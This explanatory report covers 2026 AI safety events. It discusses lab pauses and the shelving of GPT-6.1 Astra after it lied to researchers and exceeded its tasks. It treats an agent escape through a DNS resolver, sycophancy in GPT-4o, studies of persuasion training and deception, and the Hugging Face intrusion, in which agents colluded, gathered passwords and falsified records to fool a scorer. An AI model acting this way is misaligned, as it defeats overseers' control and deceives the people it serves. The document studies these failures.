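Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether current work would produce one.

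Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that doesn't divide the danger between the technology and the race. The rest of his reply is more informative, because if a company that is trying its best has no solution, the problem is at least partly technical, as the rogue-AI account holds. But the lack of a solution doesn't explain why the company continues. Stanciuc attributes that to the race, in which nobody believes they can stop alone.

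OpenAI's leaders described the same trap that week. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement might be difficult to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

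### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI had already paused training once on its own, for two weeks, while it improved its security after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited two reasons for concern, that incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

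Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra that same month, so the written policy changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

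The improved security soon failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes a test on 20 September in which an agent had to search for information without internet access. The agent could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and found a way to send questions through it to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the escape five days later and again paused training of its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

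On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal findings reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour.

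These decisions count against the simplest version of the industry-incentive account, in which a company under pressure releases whatever it has. They are less of a problem for the formal models. In the worked example with five firms and no shared loss, each firm still spends more than half its effort on safety. A race is therefore compatible with some real caution, and OpenAI's reason for stopping matters more than the fact that it stopped.

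Law explains part of what happened in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI therefore knew that officials were willing to interfere with a release. It also had reason to fear lawsuits and new rules, because its escaped agents had affected government websites in the United States and Australia. But the June request concerned access to a finished model, while the July and September pauses stopped training.

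Altman was clearly concerned about reputation. In mid-September he said that putting more weight on safety would have downsides but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI also announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing suggests that reputation may have influenced the decision, though the model's behaviour in tests would have been a good reason to delay it even without the meeting.

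Fear of the models fits the two pauses best. Both followed escapes, and in September OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether, which is more than a public gesture would require. A company has an ordinary reason to switch off agents that attack strangers' computers, so the fear need not have been of human extinction. Stopping may also have been cheaper because computing power was short. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had halted new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT subscription because Astra was using so much capacity.

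Conscience may also have played a part, but these cases don't show whether it did, because OpenAI had selfish reasons to act in every one. Customers would soon have noticed a model that lied to them and opened applications without permission, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is what one would expect if, as Askell and colleagues argue, markets punish visible faults. It would be much better evidence that a company puts safety above competition if it gave up releasing a model that pleased its customers but carried a small chance of catastrophe, with no incident or official request to prompt the decision.

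Shelving the model was also a limited sacrifice for OpenAI, which had released three GPT-6 models in September and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### What Anthropic promised to do alone

Dario Amodei responded to the September alarm with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One of his reasons is that AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

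He also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little about alignment from them. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two of such study, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

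Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Its evaluators would check whether it kept its safety promises and would examine both how it trained its models and the finished products.

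In the essay, Amodei says commercial pressure makes other risks worse, including the loss of control over AI. He hopes that coordination would give developers time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". He is describing a prisoner's dilemma in which he is a participant, and he notes that some forms of agreement would be "legally challenging".

Within days, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of competition law to allow talks about safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

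Competition law discourages such agreements for a good reason. If rival carmakers agreed to bring out new models more slowly, their customers would wait longer and probably pay more. Subscribers who want better chatbots can make the same complaint about AI companies. The difference is that a faster AI race may endanger people who are not customers. Public statements are also weaker evidence of an agreement than a private deal would be. Even so, the suit gives executives a reason to avoid conversations that could end the race, and an excuse if they would rather not slow down.

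In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him about commercial incentives, but argues that companies should not set the pace. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei made them, and Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf also writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

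Karpf is most persuasive on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. If they earned far less than the engineers working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's funders matched the engineers' salaries, the evaluators would not be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

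The first results are mixed. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. An evaluator that Anthropic had completely captured would be unlikely to have published that criticism. But Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Nobody outside Anthropic could overrule that decision, which is Karpf's point.

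### Fourteen days

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, a few weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In it, Amodei proposes that US law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a speed limit to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement, and set a safer overall pace.

Without waiting for a law, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved from making models more capable to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company also used the time to find and fix over 18,000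 security problems in its internal systems, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic CEO Amodei suggests a legal speed limit that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and can still use the model for other work during that time, including safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors to keep up in the AI race.

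The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can stop. Six 14-day waits would then delay the disaster by 84 days, while the waits that Amodei recommends for everyone would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

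Amodei's defence is that even six weeks is a lot in this race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of that post, used rough numbers to argue that stopping alone could be a mistake. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most advanced systems quickly, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, stopping would make the world less safe.

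That calculation assumes that Anthropic's stopping would not affect what the other companies do. If a slower industry would have a 90% chance of success, stopping would be the better choice if it had more than a two-thirds chance of persuading the others to slow down. Few people would put the chance that high for a sudden halt. In Gan's model, the other labs ignore smaller delays. Anthropic's delays are probably worth more for the security work they allow than for any effect on its rivals.

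Amodei believes that one company can influence the others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that staying ahead accelerates the field.

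Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and had other work to do before the next. The staff transfers and the public deadline make a sham less likely but do not rule it out. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though the rise could have had many causes.

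No particular failure forced Anthropic's delay, so of the decisions of 2026 it comes closest to the harder test that GPT-6.1 Astra could not provide. The delay is also what we would expect from a company with a lead if the industry-incentive account is right. Amodei has said how long he thinks the whole industry needs to wait, and Anthropic will wait less than a quarter of that time. Part of the gap could be caution about a first experiment, but competition is the more obvious explanation.

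On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. They also defend competition, which they think drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

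### Staff who doubt that the models can be released

Both essays followed a report by Mills (2026) on 24 November, which drew on more than two dozen sources. It said the two companies had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

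The sources' technical worries are about rogue AI. More capable models are better at reward hacking, and sometimes get around safety measures to do it. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The most advanced models now show less of this reasoning and, according to the sources, sometimes write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them.

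Employees with direct knowledge of the models also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited its delayed pretraining.

Mills does not name the sources, and "many employees" could be a small minority of the staff at two large companies. The employees' fears about executives are also forecasts, like Coxon's. Still, people who know these models well describe both dangers together, and they disagree about whether more time would be enough.

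One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies, which would remove the pressure to release them early. But an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer were running on unreleased models, which supports the spokesperson's point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, accordingly describes safeguards for research and internal use as well as for products.

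Secrecy would not end the race either. A company could still use its hidden model to build a better one before its rivals did, and it would have no customers to notice when something went wrong.

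## How training for users and revenue makes models harmful

Customers can reward a model's faults as well as report them. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot counts how often they approve of an answer or come back the next day, to learn which version they like. If it then trains the chatbot on those counts, the chatbot may learn to flatter or mislead people. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

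### How flattery got into ChatGPT

OpenAI updates its models using reinforcement learning with several *reward signals*, which are separate scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

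As an invented example, suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 9 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the other 20%, the honest answer wins by 8.0 to 5.8. If the main signal counts for only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.4 to 6.0, so training strengthens it instead.

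Before the release, OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had only those impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

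*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the company. Engineers made many versions of an update to ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. One version, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

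User approval therefore influenced the result twice, first as a training signal and then in the choice between finished versions. Neither account says that OpenAI trained the model directly on return rates. But if people return more often to versions that flatter them more, a company that picks the version with the highest return rate will tend to release a more flattering one.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained of flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator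 claimed to have extracted the old instructions, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". Some of the flattery may have come from those instructions rather than the new training.

The version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, as Altman acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper, the New York Times, found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and some families have sued. The cases do not show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. Also, an update that lasted a few days can't explain problems that continued through the summer.

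OpenAI promised after the withdrawal that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo about the threat from Google, Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*.

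User preference signals were already a large part of GPT-4o's success. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes a method OpenAI internally called "local user preference optimization", which used comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these comparisons were more popular with users but barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning.

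OpenAI eventually set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, despite a revolt by devoted users, Fortune (2026) reports. Officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because its harmful effects were hard to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day, so the decision cost OpenAI far less than it would have a year earlier.

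Commercial pressure helps to explain why OpenAI cared so much about return rates and gave good numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. But that pressure was not strictly necessary, because a charity that trained a free chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could have made the same mistake.

### Why nobody has to plan the flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the mechanism mathematically. They study training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot then trains on that program's scores. In an idealised version of this training, the chance of giving answer *y* to a message *x* becomes

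$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the chance before training, *r* is the reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. ∝ means the chances are rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training, and agreement receives one point more reward than correction. If β, the strength of the training, is 1, the model will agree 54% of the time afterward, rising to 76% if β is 2. A model with much higher confidence in the facts, which agrees only 1% of the time before training, will reach 7% when β is 2. Knowledge gives some protection, but less as β increases.

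Training makes flattering answers more common because they score well, even if no engineer wanted them. This can happen without the model seeking reward, because the training calculation doesn't refer to a goal or a plan.

Shapira and colleagues trace the extra point for agreement to the people comparing the answers. If those people favour agreement strongly enough, the reward model will score it higher. In the experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common and pushed models towards sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. A company could use a similar penalty, but would have to accept lower scores on the measure based on its users' judgements.

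Real users seem to approve of some conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give people false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

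Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were still rated above average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to press thumbs-down, so ratings are least useful when the deception has worked.

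Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, had Claude answer each 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. The selected answers were about as likely to be harmful as answers chosen without it. That is a better result than expected from the raw ratings, but it means the reward model gave little protection against harmful answers.

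Time spent with a chatbot is a dubious measure for similar reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of people who often exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, and more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. These messages may not have caused the extra length, since lonely or infatuated people may prompt them and also talk for longer. But a company that rewarded long conversations would still be rewarding those that contained such messages.

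Warning people about flattery may not be enough to protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into a false belief when the user suspects flattery but doesn't know how much there is. Users in the model quickly see through a chatbot that flatters too much. If real people behave similarly, public complaints will remove crude flattery like HH's more reliably than subtler flattery.

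This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the model did not behave as OpenAI had said it wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A critic quoted in Fortune in 2025 found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", though "goals" may be too strong a word for a habit of agreeing. Commercial pressure can therefore help cause the misalignment with which the rogue-AI account begins, but the later steps in that account need further evidence.

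### Training models to win customers and votes

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its update is poor evidence about the effect of any one of them. El and Zou (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

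In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In the other, called *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new examples per task, and used GPT-4o to look for deceptive sales claims and numbers that did not appear in the source. The results below are for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

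| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements rose after training, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also increased.

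El and Zou's best-known figures make the tradeoff between success and honesty look more consistent than it was. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same model and method, but the rise was from 17 misleading posts to roughly 49 out of 1,024. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from about nine to 13 while its sales hardly improved, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

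The simulated audience is another weakness. El and Zou repeated the experiment but replaced the short biographies of the simulated people with their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive, and deceptive selling and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. But the rate of invented numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

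Human participants preferred Llama's trained sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated shoppers to measure appeal, but the participants judged only which description would make them more likely to buy. A real customer who discovered that the case was not silicone could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication in this way.

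The study also lacked a control group trained on randomly picked messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from extra training of any kind. The "competition" was between two messages from the same model, so a monopolist that wanted to sell more could have trained the model the same way. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a developer trains for persuasion, but not whether having more rivals makes developers do so.

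### Evidence from real advertising

Companies already train models on commercial results. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe a model that Meta trained to write advertisements, using past click rates as the reward. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those who received this model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who received an earlier model that imitated good advertisements, a click rate of about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The advertisers chose which suggestions to use, so they could reject false ones. The trial shows that this kind of training works commercially, but its main results cover clicks and use of the tool, and don't show whether the advertisements became less truthful.

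*Interactor* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a live test, in which a company used a system to write search ad descriptions for more than 140,000 advertisers. Revenue rose by 0.74%, and the share of descriptions that human judges gave the top grade for quality rose by seven percentage points. Quality covers more than honesty, so a highly graded description can still mislead. But revenue and quality improved together, at a company that treated human evaluation as a crucial step before release.

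Experiments with simulated agents have also given mixed results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short run of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in lying, while training for honesty reduced it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against one another for work often deceived even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission made them lie more but didn't help them win, and one group of models won 66% of its longer contests with permission, compared with 80% when deception wasn't mentioned. Training for profit may therefore favour a moderate amount of lying. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns that real agents trained to maximise financial gain could do the same.

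None of these studies follows the whole process in a live market, from training on a commercial measure to a measured rise in deception. OpenAI's update is the closest real example, and *Moloch's Bargain* is the closest experiment. They make the process plausible, but it is still quite uncertain how often it happens and how much a second measure, such as human grading, can prevent it.

### Whether flattery could lead to catastrophe

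A flattering chatbot is a much smaller danger than the end of human control. OpenAI's users noticed HH within days, and the company could simply restore an older version. Exaggerated advertising is an old problem, and consumer law already deals with it. Even the worst harms to individuals, including deaths, do not add up to a catastrophe that society could not recover from. Cigarettes, for example, have harmed many people for decades without threatening humanity.

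Those who worry about the extrapolation reply that training would keep selecting behaviour in the same way as models became more capable. A chatbot trained to get thumbs-up ratings can only write text, but an agent that runs a company's subscriptions and is trained to keep customers could also make cancelling harder, hide complaints or alter the figures its managers see. Training would strengthen any of these behaviours that raised the agent's score, just as it strengthened flattery.

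Training could also begin to reward a dishonest tactic as an agent becomes more capable. Suppose the tactic adds 5 points to the agent's score when nobody notices and subtracts 50 when somebody does. If people notice it 20% of the time, it loses 6 points on average, and training discourages it. If a more skilful agent is caught only 5% of the time, the same tactic gains 2.25 points on average, and training encourages it, even though the company's incentives and penalties have not changed. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH is therefore only partly reassuring, because users could see the flattery and might not notice a subtler tactic.

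Catastrophe could also happen without an AI system escaping human control. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 argument, known as "you get what you measure". In their reading, people could lose the ability to see the state of the world accurately or to judge it by their own values. They also suggest that teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values. That would be an early stage of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

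The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the assumption that deception will remain a good way to score. A more capable agent may find honest ways to keep customers, such as fixing what they complain about. Companies also have a strong reason to stop an agent from deceiving them, though they may not have a strong reason to stop it from deceiving customers. Shapira and colleagues cite research finding that sycophancy tends to rise with model size, but GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o because OpenAI had worked on the problem.

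Researchers could get better evidence by training several generations of agents, each more capable than the last, to keep the customers of a simulated business. They would train some agents on customer retention alone, some on retention plus an independent check of their honesty, and a control group on randomly chosen examples. The extrapolation would gain support if the agents trained on retention alone deceived customers more as they became more capable, and especially if they began to deceive the company too, for instance by falsifying reports or trying to avoid monitoring. If they misled customers but stayed honest with their managers, the problem would be serious but familiar, and consumer protection would be a better model for solving it than containing a rogue machine.

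## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, explained both ways

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the closest thing so far to a case of a rogue machine. Much of what outsiders know about its causes comes from three documents published on 26 August. OpenAI released two of them, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026), describes what the agents did and wrote, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

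### What the agents were trying to do

No person directed the intrusion. OpenAI had given each agent its own exercise from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw, and had told it to use only that flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

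The agents' written reasoning has shown that many of them knew they were going beyond their task, although Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution" and carried on. Another noted that outside systems were beyond the intended scope, but reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. A third hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent treated as permission.

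Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". This looks like instrumental convergence, since access is useful for almost any aim. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 66 as interested in shared systems or passwords in general, though the investigators had no time to check the tags carefully.

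Other agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Even the agent that first got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private information vetoed a plan to email a real person and ask for access. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. None of them alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered doing so.

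News reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood gave Forlini (2026) a different explanation, reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They said that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make those answers look honestly earned. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Of the 100 agents whose motives were classified, about 60% mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, but the two motives were often hard to separate.

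The agents expected the scorer to check how they found each answer, as they had read in a public paper, but OpenAI's version didn't. They could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Højmark and colleagues measured similar behavior in o3, which acted on what it expected its grader to reward even when it had learned that its developer wanted something else.

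The intrusion supports the early steps of the rogue-AI account. The agents pursued something OpenAI had not chosen, broke a rule they understood, and gathered access along the way. The later steps are mostly missing. The agents put a great deal of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, but they did so to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

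The agents also didn't show much interest in keeping themselves running. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise or end their run, because the results would help the others. One that still had a very large budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A defender of the rogue-AI account could answer that the agents had come to aim for the group's success and treated single copies as expendable. The messages fit that explanation, but they also fit a model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful to its teammates.

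### What OpenAI had rewarded

OpenAI trained the research model to collaborate and to persist at difficult work, but it also unintentionally rewarded the model for cheating. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and was scored as successful. In another, an agent had to change the time on a social media post, but the page had no option for this. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and earned its reward.

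When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that agents had probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission also rose sharply. OpenAI believes this sharing spread from exercises where it had given agents a proper tool for working together.

A rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused the intrusion. Anthropic ran a more direct experiment, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, the model was inclined to break out of its environment and attack other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.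 Rewarding cheating can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, at least in a simulation and in a different company's model.

The test itself made matters worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks may have had no solution, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw.

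An agent with an impossible task can give up, report the problem or look for a way around it. OpenAI had trained this model not to give up easily, and for the test it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products allow. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to reach the message board. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

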